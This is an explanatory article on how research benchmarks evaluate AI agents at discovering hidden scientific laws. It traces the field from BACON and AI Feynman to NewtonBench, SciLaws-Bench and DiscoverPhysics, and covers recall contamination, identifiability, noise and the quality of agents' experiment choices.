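# Evaluating AI agents on scientific research: hidden answers, open-ended results and code as the answer

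## What is a research benchmark with a hidden answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that people use to compare AI systems. The best-known benchmarks for language models resemble exams. GPQA consists of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) reports that specialists get 65–74% of them right and that the leading models now exceed 90%. A score like that shows that a model knows a good deal of established science and can calculate with it, but gives little indication of whether it could find out something new. AI systems now run experiments, analyse data and write up the results, and research benchmarks are meant to measure how well they do this. In many of these benchmarks, the makers know the correct answer and hide it from the system being tested.

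That system is usually an agent, which is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or order an experiment. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses. Every score therefore measures the model and harness together, though sometimes the harness hardly matters. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) tested one model on the same 40 data-analysis tasks in four harnesses, and the totals ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, too close to rank the harnesses.

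The ground truth is the correct answer to a task, which the benchmark's makers hold and the agent must not see. For an exam, it is the answer key. Research is harder to mark, and Abram describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If the task is to prove the no-cloning theorem, a result in quantum physics that rules out copying an unknown quantum state, the proof is in textbooks. The agent can look it up or rely on recall, which means producing the answer from training memory instead of from the evidence in the task. Abram considers looking things up a virtue in a research assistant, which seems right, but the score then measures how well the agent looks things up. Cutting off the internet only partly helps, because a paper's contents also appear in Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks, any of which may be in the training data. If nobody has solved the problem, the agent cannot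 recall a solution, but the makers have nothing to mark its answer against.

Benchmark makers can invent a problem around an answer of their own, which no textbook contains, and still check every submission. Abram calls this a planted-structure problem. But an invented problem may have little to do with real science, and benchmark makers have settled on different compromises.

### Three kinds of task

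The purest hidden-answer task takes place in a simulated world, a program that returns results when the agent runs an experiment. The program generates these results from a hidden law, which is an equation or set of rules that the agent has to discover. Most of these worlds simulate physical systems, but SciGym, which *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes, simulates biological ones. Its makers remove some reactions from a model of a biochemical network, and the agent has to recover them with a fixed number of experiments.

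Simulated worlds are cheap to run, and their makers know the exact answer and can change the underlying law to create a new problem. But these worlds lack the mess of real research, and *TruthInsightBench* objects that they leave out real datasets and the standards of evidence that go with them. The setup also suggests to an agent that there is a law to find. Abram similarly argues that finding an error in a paper is much easier when a system is told that one exists than when it reviews a paper that may be fine.

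A second approach gives the agent the data from a published study and asks for a result that the study established and the benchmark's makers can check. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one example, ScienceAgentBench, breaks real papers down into tasks that a computer can run, such as writing the analysis code or producing a figure. The data have all their natural defects, and checking a number is still easy. But the answer has been published, so the agent may again recall it instead of working it out. The answer key can also be wrong. Abram points out that an agent fails if it notices an error in the original paper and computes the right value. An agent also gets no credit for a true, well-supported finding that the original study never mentioned, because the answer key doesn't include it.

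The remaining option is to let the agent write an open-ended report. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 unpublished research directions from ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories. The agent receives one of the scientist's papers with its code and data, plus a direction for a follow-up, and must produce the follow-up paper, the code and the logs. One task is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. This is close to what a scientist does. No reference answer exists, so an AI system grades each submission against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Even with an AI grader, 135 submissions took about 63 hours, or 28 minutes each, whereas a computer can test a formula against a simulated world almost instantly.

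Abram doubts that any single number can express how good a theoretical explanation is, since an explanation can be correct, plausible, clear or novel without being the others. Whether an answer matches a hidden law is a much narrower question, which is largely why researchers have kept returning to hidden laws since well before language models existed.

### From BACON to DiscoveryWorld

BACON, which Pat Langley developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s, was the first program to make real progress at finding laws in data. According to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, it combined columns of numbers in different ways until some combination came out constant. For example, three imaginary planets might orbit their sun at distances of 1, 4 and 9, with periods of 1, 8 and 27. Distance divided by period falls from 1 to 0.5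 to 0.33. Distance squared divided by period rises from 1 to 2 to 3. Distance cubed divided by period squared is 1 for all three planets, and this constant ratio is Kepler's third law.

The same few rules produced several other laws. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) reported versions of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law as well as Kepler's, and *BACON.5* (Langley and colleagues, 1981) added Snell's law of refraction and the conservation of momentum. BACON had no training memory from which to recall these laws, so the concern was how much of the work people had done before the program started. A later critique in Dutch, *Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen* ("Promises and disappointments of artificial intelligence for scientific discoveries"), objects that BACON did not use the data available to the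 original discoverers and that its method does not match theirs. At the least, a program given two clean columns of data does not have to decide which two quantities to compare.

Even so, the remaining step is not trivial for people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people Kepler's data without telling them what the numbers represented. Four found the law and a fifth person came close. Hiding the source of the data was an early guard against recall, since anyone who recognised planetary orbits might have remembered the law.

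Most of BACON's successors use symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary regression finds the best numbers for a formula whose shape is already chosen, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression searches for the shape as well. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used a kind of artificial evolution. Their program assembled random expressions from building blocks such as plus, times and sine, kept those that fitted best, recombined them and repeated the process. The data came from real objects, including a swinging double pendulum that they filmed with motion tracking.

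Schmidt and Lipson were looking for conserved quantities, but they couldn't just test whether an expression stays constant, because one like sin²(x) + cos²(x) does so whatever the pendulum does. They therefore required a candidate to predict how the measured variables change relative to one another. With that test, the program found the double pendulum's energy law after 30 to 40 hours of computing. It produced about ten equations for each system, and the researchers picked the final one by hand. They also said that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, criticizing the test itself, which was supposed to contain no assumptions about physical laws.

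A modern benchmark has a standard list of problems on which anyone can try a rival method, which this earlier work lacked. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) came closer. It turned each of 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* into a table of numbers and counted how many of the equations a program could recover. Its own program recovered all 100, while the software publicly available at the time recovered 71. On a harder set, its program raised the success rate from 15% to 90%.

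Trying every formula in order of length works only for short ones, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with length. *AI Feynman* simplified the tables first. Its table for Newton's law of gravitation had nine input columns: the gravitational constant, two masses and three coordinates for each body. Comparing physical units reduced these to six ratios. A neural network trained to reproduce the table then showed that, along two of the axes, only the difference between the bodies' positions mattered, which removed two more variables. The remaining formula split into one factor for the masses and another for the positions, and the program could fit each with a polynomial, after inverting the second. The approach works because physical laws, unlike arbitrary formulas, tend to have symmetries and parts that separate.

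SRBench, which La Cava and colleagues introduced in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), standardised the testing of symbolic regression methods. They ran 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. Some were real datasets for which nobody knows the true formula, and more than 100 were physics equations from the Feynman collection. These equations were correct, but according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), their data values were sampled uniformly from standardised ranges and so did not properly represent the phenomena that the equations describe. SRBench remains in use, and in *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues nearly doubled the number of methods in it.

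In these tests a program receives a finished table and cannot ask for another measurement. Scientists can take more measurements, and so can a language model with tools, so researchers began building worlds for agents to explore. Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024) built a text world called *DISCOVERYWORLD*, partly because real experiments are often too expensive to use as a test. The agent moves around a small grid, picks up objects and uses instruments on them. There are 120 tasks in eight themes, from dating artefacts to preparing a rocket launch. In one, the agent must start a reactor by setting it to the right frequency, which requires measuring some crystals and working out that a crystal's frequency equals 96 times its density reading plus 102.

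Eleven scientists with a master's degree or doctorate completed 66% of the normal and challenge tasks on average. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 18% of the tasks at those levels and 38% of the easy ones. The harness did seem to matter here, because the same model completed only 18% of the easy tasks in another harness. The scientists did a little worse (55%) when Jansen and colleagues checked whether they had found the explanation. Some who got stuck had tried every possible crystal frequency.

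Those agent results are now out of date. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), newer models had one attempt each at tasks from five of the themes. Claude Fable completed three and Gemini 4 completed two, but single attempts are not enough to rank them. *Unsatz* (2026), a more recent set of 80 hidden worlds, is a better guide to the current level. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of them, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and none of the other seven agents solved more than 24.

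### A world with a different law of gravity

A small example makes the set-up concrete. It comes from Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, a collection of simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. In our universe, the gravitational force between two masses m1 and m2 at a distance r is

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

where G is a constant. In the simulated world it is

F = G′ × m1 × m2 / r^1.5

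with a different constant, G′. Gravity there still weakens with distance, but more slowly.

The agent does not see this formula. It chooses values for the two masses and the distance, and in the simplest version of the task the program returns the force. It has up to 10 rounds, with at most 20 combinations per round, so it can collect up to 200 measurements. In some runs it can also write and run Python code to analyse them. The inputs and outputs have plain names, including one for gravitational force, so any model trained on physics textbooks will have a strong first guess at the formula.

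Two measurements are enough to show that the guess is wrong. If the agent keeps both masses fixed and doubles the distance, the force would drop to 25% of its old value under Newton's law. In this world it drops to 1/2^1.5, or about 35%. The agent can recover the exponent by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of the old force to the new one by the logarithm of 2, which gives 1.5. Doubling either mass doubles the force, so the force depends on the masses as it does in Newton's law. The agent can then calculate the constant from any single measurement.

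When it has finished, the agent must submit the law as a Python function that takes the two masses and the distance and returns the force. A correct submission could be as short as this, with 8e-8 standing in for whatever constant the agent has estimated:

```
def discovered_law(m1, m2, dist):
    return 8e-8 * m1 * m2 / dist**1.5
```

In NewtonBench, that function is the whole answer. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark, also requires the agent to explain in words how its world works.

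## How is a hidden law made so that a model cannot recall it?

A hidden-law test works only if the agent doesn't already know the law. The 100 textbook equations in AI Feynman fail this requirement badly. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a description of each quantity and its inputs, but no data, and asked for the formula. GPT-6 produced the right formula for 76% of the equations.

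One option is to use real laws too obscure for a model to know, but these are scarce. Zheng and colleagues list two such collections, with four and five problems. Most benchmark makers invent laws instead. They want the laws to resemble real science, to be numerous, and to be impossible for models to recall. Zheng and colleagues argue that every earlier method gave up one of these goals.

### Rewriting a formula or inventing one

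*LLM-SRBench* (2025) contains two sets of problems, and the makers produced each set by a different method. For the 111 problems in LSR-Transform, they took formulas from AI Feynman and solved them for a different variable. One of the originals gives the average energy E stored in an oscillating mass that an outside force keeps in motion:

E = ¼ × m × (ω² + ω0²) × x²

Here m is the mass, x is the amplitude, ω is the frequency of the outside force and ω0 is the natural frequency of the oscillator. The rewritten problem asks for the mass instead:

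m = 4E / (x² × (ω² + ω0²))

Few textbooks print the second formula, but anyone who remembers the first can derive it, so rewriting a formula gives less protection as models get better at algebra. When the benchmark came out, models given only a problem's description, without its data, got 2–7% of the answers right. Zheng and colleagues later repeated the test with five stronger models, which got 29–35%. On the oscillator problem, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote down the energy formula and solved it for the mass.

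The 128 problems in LSR-Synth combine known scientific terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction might use up a substance at a rate k × A, where A is the concentration. A problem in this style could add a term such as c × sin(A) and ask for the whole formula. No textbook contains that formula, so no model can recall it. But there is no chemical reason to expect a sine term, and Zheng and colleagues object that such equations don't correspond to anything in the real world.

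A high score is hard to interpret if scientific knowledge doesn't help with the invented part. In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the problems can distinguish a model's scientific knowledge from an ordinary search through combinations of functions. They built a search program that is not told what the variables stand for, and examined how much its success depends on the functions in its library. Such a program can succeed without any knowledge of chemistry if its library happens to cover the invented terms. Yao and colleagues add that their findings don't weaken the protection against recalling complete formulas.

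### Altering a known law

NewtonBench starts from a real law and changes its structure. Zheng and colleagues first write the law as an expression tree, in which each operator sits above the things it operates on. Newton's law of gravitation looks like this:

```
÷
├── ×
│   ├── G
│   └── ×
│       ├── m1
│       └── m2
└── ^
    ├── r
    └── 2
```

They then change an operator or a number somewhere in the tree. Replacing the 2 at the bottom with 1.5 gives the altered law of gravity from the earlier example. One or two changes make an "easy" law, one or two more make a "medium" law, and another one or two make a "hard" law. One of the sequences for gravity runs:

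- Easy: F = G′ × m1 × m2 / r^1.5
- Medium: F = G′ × (m1 × m2)² / r^1.5
- Hard: F = G′ × (m1 + m2)² / r^1.5

Each change makes the law's units inconsistent. In Newton's law, G has units of m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², so multiplying it by two masses and dividing by a squared distance gives a force. When r² becomes r^1.5, the constant G′ needs units of m^2.5 kg⁻¹ s⁻² for the result to still be a force. Every law in the benchmark therefore needs at least one constant whose units can be adjusted in this way.

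Three of the co-authors, all with a physics background, chose the changes by hand. No change could introduce new variables or simply undo an earlier change. The co-authors made three sequences of changes for each of 12 laws, including Coulomb's law, Snell's law and radioactive decay. Each sequence has three levels, which gives nine versions of every law, or 108 in all.

A law can have consistent units and still be implausible. In one of the hard versions of gravity, F = G′ × (m1² + m2²) × r², the force grows with the square of the distance. Another version leaves out the second mass. Zheng and colleagues accept that some of their laws could not hold in our universe and present them as tests of reasoning.

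Finally, they place each law in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the agent sees the law's output directly. In the other two, a simple system and a complex one, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent has to work back to it from other measurements. For the speed of sound, the simple system is a gas chamber with a wall at one end. The agent chooses the gas's properties, its temperature and the distance to the wall, and the program returns the time an echo takes to come back. Because the sound travels there and back, the agent can divide twice the distance by the time to get the speed, and then look for the law that governs it. Complex systems work the same way but usually take more steps. For gravity, the agent sees bodies moving in a line or in orbit and has to infer the force.

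To check that recall doesn't help, Zheng and colleagues gave three models the descriptions without any data. None got any law right, even with a hint that the law differed from the real one. For the medium law above, GPT-4.1 guessed an inverse-cube law.

### How models did on NewtonBench

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, and GPT-5 did best, recovering 75.9% of the laws. A language model judged whether each submitted formula had the right structure. The table shows GPT-5's results by setting, averaged over four runs without a code interpreter.

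| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law on its own | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

GPT-5 did well on hard laws when it could see their output directly, but much worse when it also had to work out the surrounding system. The gap between models was also widest on hard laws in complex systems, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.7% and none of the others reached 6%.

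All of these measurements were exact, unlike real ones. Zheng and colleagues added random noise in a separate test with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and even the lowest level they tried, 0.0001, reduced its accuracy by 12–16%. Accuracy kept falling as they raised the noise to 0.1, while the error in the formulas' predictions stayed fairly stable. GPT-5-mini evidently still found formulas that fitted about as well, but fewer had the right structure.

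Access to a Python interpreter raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9%, but surprisingly, all six models that scored above 40% without code did worse with it. GPT-5's score fell slightly, to 73.3%, a drop not much larger than the variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell further, from 50.6% to 40.9%.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that weak models benefit from code because they are bad at arithmetic. Strong models can already do the arithmetic, so they use code mostly to fit formulas, and they settle too early on one that is good enough. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the hidden law Q = m × c^2.5 × ΔT, an altered version of the law that relates heat to mass, specific heat and temperature change. Without code, the model worked out the exponent from the fact that doubling c multiplied the heat by about 5.7. With code, it kept writing checks for whole-number exponents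 until it ran out of turns, then submitted the textbook law, which its first check had ruled out.

Two runs are weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used a smaller share of exploratory words, such as "alternatively", when it could run code. They call this measure a stylistic heuristic and the evidence correlational, so it suggests a cause but doesn't establish one.

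*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) also found that an interpreter helps a weak model. On medium laws with no surrounding systems, GPT-4.1 recovered 4 of 24 without an interpreter and 9 of 24 with one. The paper did not test a strong model, so the finding about strong models still rests on the original experiment.

More recent scores exist, but only for smaller models that don't compare well with GPT-5. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, late November 2026) tested three of them. In a plain harness, Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered 37.7% of the laws, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6% and Muse-Glimmer-30B 66.5%. A harness that makes the model keep a record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one raised the scores to 53.0%, 60.9% and 72.1%, but none of the three recovered more than 18% of the hard laws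 in complex systems. Yu and colleagues adapted the plain harness to the interaction loop that all their methods share, so small differences from the 2025 results may come from the set-up.

The harness can matter even more than this. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) reached 67.6% with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. It combined the model with PySR, a symbolic regression program, and with software that chooses the experiments. Those programs presumably account for much of the score.

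### Adding a term to a published formula

Huang and colleagues tried to keep their altered laws closer to real science. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from six disciplines, each with a published formula and real data. In one half, SciLaws-Real, the model must find a formula that fits the real data and makes scientific sense. The other half, SciLaws-Parallel, turns each problem into a simulated world with a new hidden law.

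A hidden law starts as a published formula, preferably one whose errors on the real data show little pattern. Several AI agents propose changes to the formula's structure. Proposals that run, fit the data adequately and respect the scientific constraints go to a judge, which picks one that is simple and physically plausible. For example, a published formula may predict how strongly the ground shakes during an earthquake, and the hidden law adds a term for anelastic attenuation, the energy that seismic waves lose to the rock as they travel.

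The simulator gets its constants and its noise from the real data. Huang and colleagues fit the new law to the data and look at what is left over, meaning the differences between the real measurements and the law's values. When the agent runs an experiment, the simulator returns

result = hidden law + α × leftover difference

with the difference drawn at random from real measurements made under similar conditions. (For quantities that span a wide range, it does this on a logarithmic scale.) Before drawing, it subtracts the average difference in that region. Otherwise the world would follow the hidden law plus some unexplained trend, and an agent that described the world correctly would get the wrong answer. The factor α is 1 if the real noise is mild. If the noise is strong, α shrinks it until its variance is one-ninth of the variance of the law's own output, so that the law accounts for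 about 90% of the variation.

The result looks much more like real research than a force that grows with distance, but a plausible new term may not be very new. Seismologists have long known about anelastic attenuation, so a model trained on seismology might add it without much help from the data. Since AI agents proposed the changes, the hidden laws may also be biased towards what language models are likely to suggest.

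Models may also know the published part of each formula, so Huang and colleagues tested whether they could recall it. They gave fourteen models the name, units and typical range of every variable in each problem, but no data, and had each model write the formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five attempts matched the structure of the best published formula. All fourteen models recalled 11 of the 118 formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light. None of them recalled 46, and some but not all recalled the other 61. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the largest share, 44.1%.

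The audit can't distinguish a formula the model remembered from one it worked out from the units and descriptions, as o4-mini did with the oscillator. This hardly matters for a benchmark, because either way the model doesn't need the data.

Recall helped agents find only the published part of a hidden law. They recovered at least that part 92% of the time when every model could recall the published formula, and 61% of the time when no model could. But they recovered the complete law, including the added terms, only 12–13% of the time in either case. On the Beer–Lambert problem, all fourteen found the published form and none found the rest. This is fairly good evidence that the added terms keep models from recalling the complete law. Because an agent can still earn partial credit from memory, the share of complete laws is the better measure. GPT-6 had the highest share, 42%.

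### Can the experiments single out the law?

A law that a model cannot recall may also be impossible to discover. The test is fair only if the permitted experiments can rule out every other candidate law, a property statisticians call identifiability.

The easy and hard laws of gravity above show how this can go wrong. If an agent always chooses two equal masses, m, the easy law contains m × m, or m², and the hard law contains (m + m)², or 4m². The constant G′ can absorb the 4, so both laws fit every measurement. A single comparison with unequal masses is enough to distinguish them. If the agent replaces masses of 2 and 2 with masses of 1 and 3 at the same distance, the force falls by a quarter under the easy law and doesn't change under the hard one. Kabra and colleagues regard this kind of ambiguity as the main obstacle to finding laws in a fixed table of data, where the agent cannot request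 the measurement it needs.

In NewtonBench the agent can run experiments, and Zheng and colleagues prove that a finite number of them is enough to solve every task if the measurements are exact. Because the agent knows the other equations in a system, it can work backwards from its observations to the hidden law's output. The hidden law also comes from a finite list of possible structures, and with the right measurements, only one structure fits, with only one set of constants.

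The proof assumes that a suitable set of measurements exists, which is most of what one would want proved, and it doesn't show that the 200 measurements an agent may take are enough. In practice the limit seems generous. One of Mandve and Fernando's harnesses recovered more medium laws with about nine measurements per law than a free-form agent did with 22 to 43, though the harness also did some of the calculations automatically.

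Noise makes the problem harder. SciLaws-Parallel limits the noise relative to the output of the whole law but sets no separate limit for the added term. This may be a weakness, because noise could hide a small term even when the law as a whole is clear. All fourteen models miss the added part of the Beer–Lambert problem. They may have reasoned badly, or the experiments may not have contained the answer. Finding out which would require comparing the size of each added term with the noise.

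### Why some worlds stay private

A model may remember a hidden law if it was trained on a paper that prints it, and Zheng and colleagues print all of their altered laws in theirs. The three models that scored zero without data all came out before the paper did, so their scores don't show whether later models can recall the laws. Repeating the test without data on each new model would show whether it can.

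To prevent recall, benchmark makers can keep some worlds private and run the tests themselves, though they also have to keep the agent from accessing the law during a run. But outsiders then can't check whether a private law makes sense or whether the experiments can identify it. A reasonable compromise is to publish everything except the law. *ChemWorld* (2026) built six pairs of simulated chemistry worlds. The two worlds in each pair have the same tasks, instruments, materials and scoring, but differ in one private law. *ChemWorld* ran the same actions with the same random noise in both, so any difference in the results had to come from the law. This design lets the makers replace a leaked law without changing the public part of the benchmark.

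Another option is to use laws that are newer than the model. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) took relations from 23 papers that appeared between April and September 2026, after the reported end of the tested models' training data. The laws come from real research, although the simulated versions simplify them. Each new model needs a test built from newer papers, because it may have been trained on the ones used for the last model. Zhao and colleagues also note that they rely on the dates AI companies report, so they can't rule out that a model was trained on one of the papers.

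### Do altered laws penalise sound knowledge?

Physicists are right to expect gravity to follow an inverse-square law, so it seems perverse to mark an agent down for expecting the same. A model that knew less physics might even have an advantage.

Zhao and colleagues have the most direct evidence on this, because they pair each original law with an altered version and keep everything else the same. They gave nine models four preset measurements and asked for the exact formula. The models succeeded 58.6% of the time on average for the well-known laws, but never for the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge may keep the models from accepting the new law.

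Another result points to a different explanation. When the models were shown both formulas and asked which one applied, GPT-5.5 succeeded 95% of the time on both the original and the altered laws. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 98.3% of the time on the original laws and 96.7% on the altered ones. These models readily gave up the familiar law when they were shown the alternative, but they couldn't work out the alternative from four measurements, which will often be too few to determine a formula with several variables. The original laws are easier because the models can recall what the measurements don't determine. Even with no data, GPT-6 Astra's predictions for the original laws scored 0.64 out of 1.

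The usual defence of altered laws is that they don't penalise an agent for starting with what it knows. In NewtonBench, the altered law often resembles the real one, and an agent that begins with the textbook formula wastes only a measurement or two. It fails only if it keeps the familiar law after the data contradict it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the law of heat, and a scientist who did that would also be making a mistake.

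I find this convincing for an exponent of 1.5 and less so for a force that grows with distance.

A sense of what is physically plausible usually helps scientists, but in the stranger worlds it misleads the agent at every step, so a low score there may partly reflect good judgement about our own universe. SciLaws-Parallel selects its hidden laws for plausibility, so this objection applies less to it. GPT-6 still missed more than half of the complete laws there, so strange physics can't be the only thing that makes these tasks hard.

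## How does the agent run experiments, and what do its choices contribute?

An agent can find a benchmark's hidden law only if its experiments reveal it. In the simplest NewtonBench tasks, the agent enters a few input values and the program returns one number. DiscoverPhysics leaves more to the agent, which studies moving particles and has to choose where to put them, how fast they start and when to measure them. Wiemann and colleagues tested how much these choices contribute by replacing them with random ones.

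### One session in DiscoverPhysics

Each session starts with a prompt telling the agent to discover the laws of a simulated universe and warning that they may differ from our own. A short protocol then explains how to request an experiment. The agent isn't told anything about the force law or any invisible particles. The benchmark has 22 such worlds, 11 public and 11 private. In one public world, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. In another, a central force acts on the particles, and they also all drift in the same direction.

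In each of up to 16 rounds, the agent can set up test particles, choosing each one's starting position and velocity, when to measure it and, in some worlds, its charge. Charge here means any property that affects how a particle responds to a force, as mass does for gravity. The simulator computes the paths, adds 5% random noise to the positions and returns the measurements. The agent can also propose a law and ask for a parameter fit. A standard least-squares routine then searches for the constants that best fit the law to the paths recorded so far, and the agent sees the result at the start of the next round.

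When it has finished, the agent submits a short explanation in words and a Python function that predicts where particles will go. It can leave up to five constants open, and the benchmark fits them to the agent's own data before running the function on new particles, this time without noise. To pass a world, the agent has to meet two conditions:

- The normalised error must be below 0.1. This is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the variance of the true paths.
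- The explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, grades it against a rubric written by people.

Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 show how much can depend on the choice of experiment. Both took place in the "oscillator" world, where a fixed particle acts on a moving one with a force proportional to 1/r. Its strength varies as a cosine of time, so the force switches between attraction and repulsion every two units of time. In the first run, the agent noticed that the test particles' velocities were oscillating, so it measured them over much longer times. It concluded that the force changes with time, checked this with a parameter fit and submitted the right law after four rounds.

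The second run differed only in its random seed. This time the agent guessed a 1/r force of constant strength from the early data, then measured at shorter and shorter times. During the first 0.1 units of time, the force's strength changes by only about 1%, which is hard to see through 5% noise. The only parameter fit the agent requested failed with an error. It submitted the constant law after five rounds, with 11 still available.

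In May 2026, Wiemann and colleagues reported results for eleven models, with five attempts per world. The table shows the five that did best.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

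Four of the other models never passed a world. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) points out that a new seed changes the noise in a world but not its law. The large difference between results from one attempt and five therefore means that the same model often finds a law in one run and misses it in the next, as Opus did with the oscillator.

More recently, *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the harness can add. It tested GPT-5.5 again, apparently on the 11 public worlds only, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table. In a plain harness, GPT-5.5 passed 7.3% of the worlds in one attempt and 27.3% within five. In the paper's own harness, it passed 56.4% in one attempt and 63.6% within five, with about a quarter fewer experiments. This harness keeps several rival models of the world, requires a definite prediction from each, and picks experiments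 on which the predictions differ most. It also has the agent revise the models in a structured way after each result, so better experiments may account for only part of the gain.

### Letting chance choose the experiments

DiscoverPhysics uses a control to isolate the effect of the agent's choice of experiments. In the random mode, the program instead of the agent sets the particles' starting conditions, drawing them from a uniform grid. The agent still sees the resulting paths and proposes laws, so any difference in its score should come from the choice of experiments.

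The two strongest models did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones. Wiemann and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from 2 to 16, and Opus 4.7 improved with every increase. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Opus at 2, 4 and 8 rounds, but after round 4 only its predictions improved significantly, not its pass rate or its explanations. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tended to choose a law early and then refine its constants. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that strong models with a code interpreter settle on an answer too soon.

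The open models did about equally well with either kind of experiment. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that these models don't make meaningful use of their experiments, which seems right. But the control can't fully show whether a model chooses uninformative experiments or chooses good ones and fails to understand the results. Giving an open model the experiments that Opus chose would help distinguish the two.

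The control may also miss some of what good choices contribute. Wiemann and colleagues describe randomizing the starting conditions but not the measurement times, which were what mattered in the oscillator world.

Their analysis of failures suggests that poor experiments are only one of several reasons the agents fail. They took the 50 runs on the public worlds in which Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 failed to predict the paths well enough, and had Opus assign each a main cause. The most common cause for Opus, in 8 of its 30 failures, was that it didn't design experiments that could distinguish between rival laws. In one gravity run, for example, it never varied the moving particle's inertia alone and wrongly concluded that inertia had no effect. Poor experimental design was the main cause of only 1 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures. Another 9 were mainly because it never considered the right kind of law, and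 8 because its code couldn't handle particles that came very close together.

These counts are rough, because each run gets a single cause and Opus judged its own failures. They also fit poorly with the paper's statement that failures come mainly from insufficient experimentation. The two problems are often hard to separate. One world has three hidden kinds of particle, one that repels the test particles and two that attract them. Both models measured the combined pull from far away but never released a test particle close to a single source, which would have shown how that source behaved. An agent that hadn't thought of different kinds of particle would have had little reason to try this.

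Sometimes the agent already has the evidence and doesn't act on it. In the world with invisible particles, Opus once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as its law predicted and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a law 3.7 standard deviations away from its own observations. Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On NewtonBench, the most common type was a claim that the agent's own data didn't support. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent recognised that the evidence contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

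### How much can an experiment teach?

Doing better than chance is a low bar. Expected information gain is a more direct measure of an experiment's quality, and for an experiment d it is

EIG(d) = E[ H(θ) − H(θ | y, d) ]

Here θ is whatever the agent doesn't know, y is the outcome of the experiment, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about θ before the experiment, and the second is the uncertainty left after seeing the outcome. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, E averages the difference over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

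NewtonBench's easy and hard laws of gravity, which equal masses can't tell apart, make a simple example. Suppose an agent has measured the force between two masses of 2 and thinks it equally likely that the force is proportional to m1 × m2 or to (m1 + m2)². The entropy of an even choice between two options is 1 bit. The agent now has to choose its next pair of masses, keeping the distance the same:

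- With masses of 3 and 3, both laws predict the same force, so the expected gain is 0 bits.
- With masses of 1 and 3, the predictions differ, so an exact measurement settles the question and gains 1 bit.
- If noise makes the second experiment point to the wrong law 10% of the time, the agent ends up 90% sure of one law. The remaining entropy is −0.9 × log2(0.9) − 0.1 × log2(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

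*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to score agents in ten simulated environments based on models from fields such as ecology and psychology. In one, the agent chooses the ages at which to measure dugongs (sea mammals related to manatees) and tries to work out how they grow. In another, the agent offers a simulated person a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and tries to predict which the person will choose.

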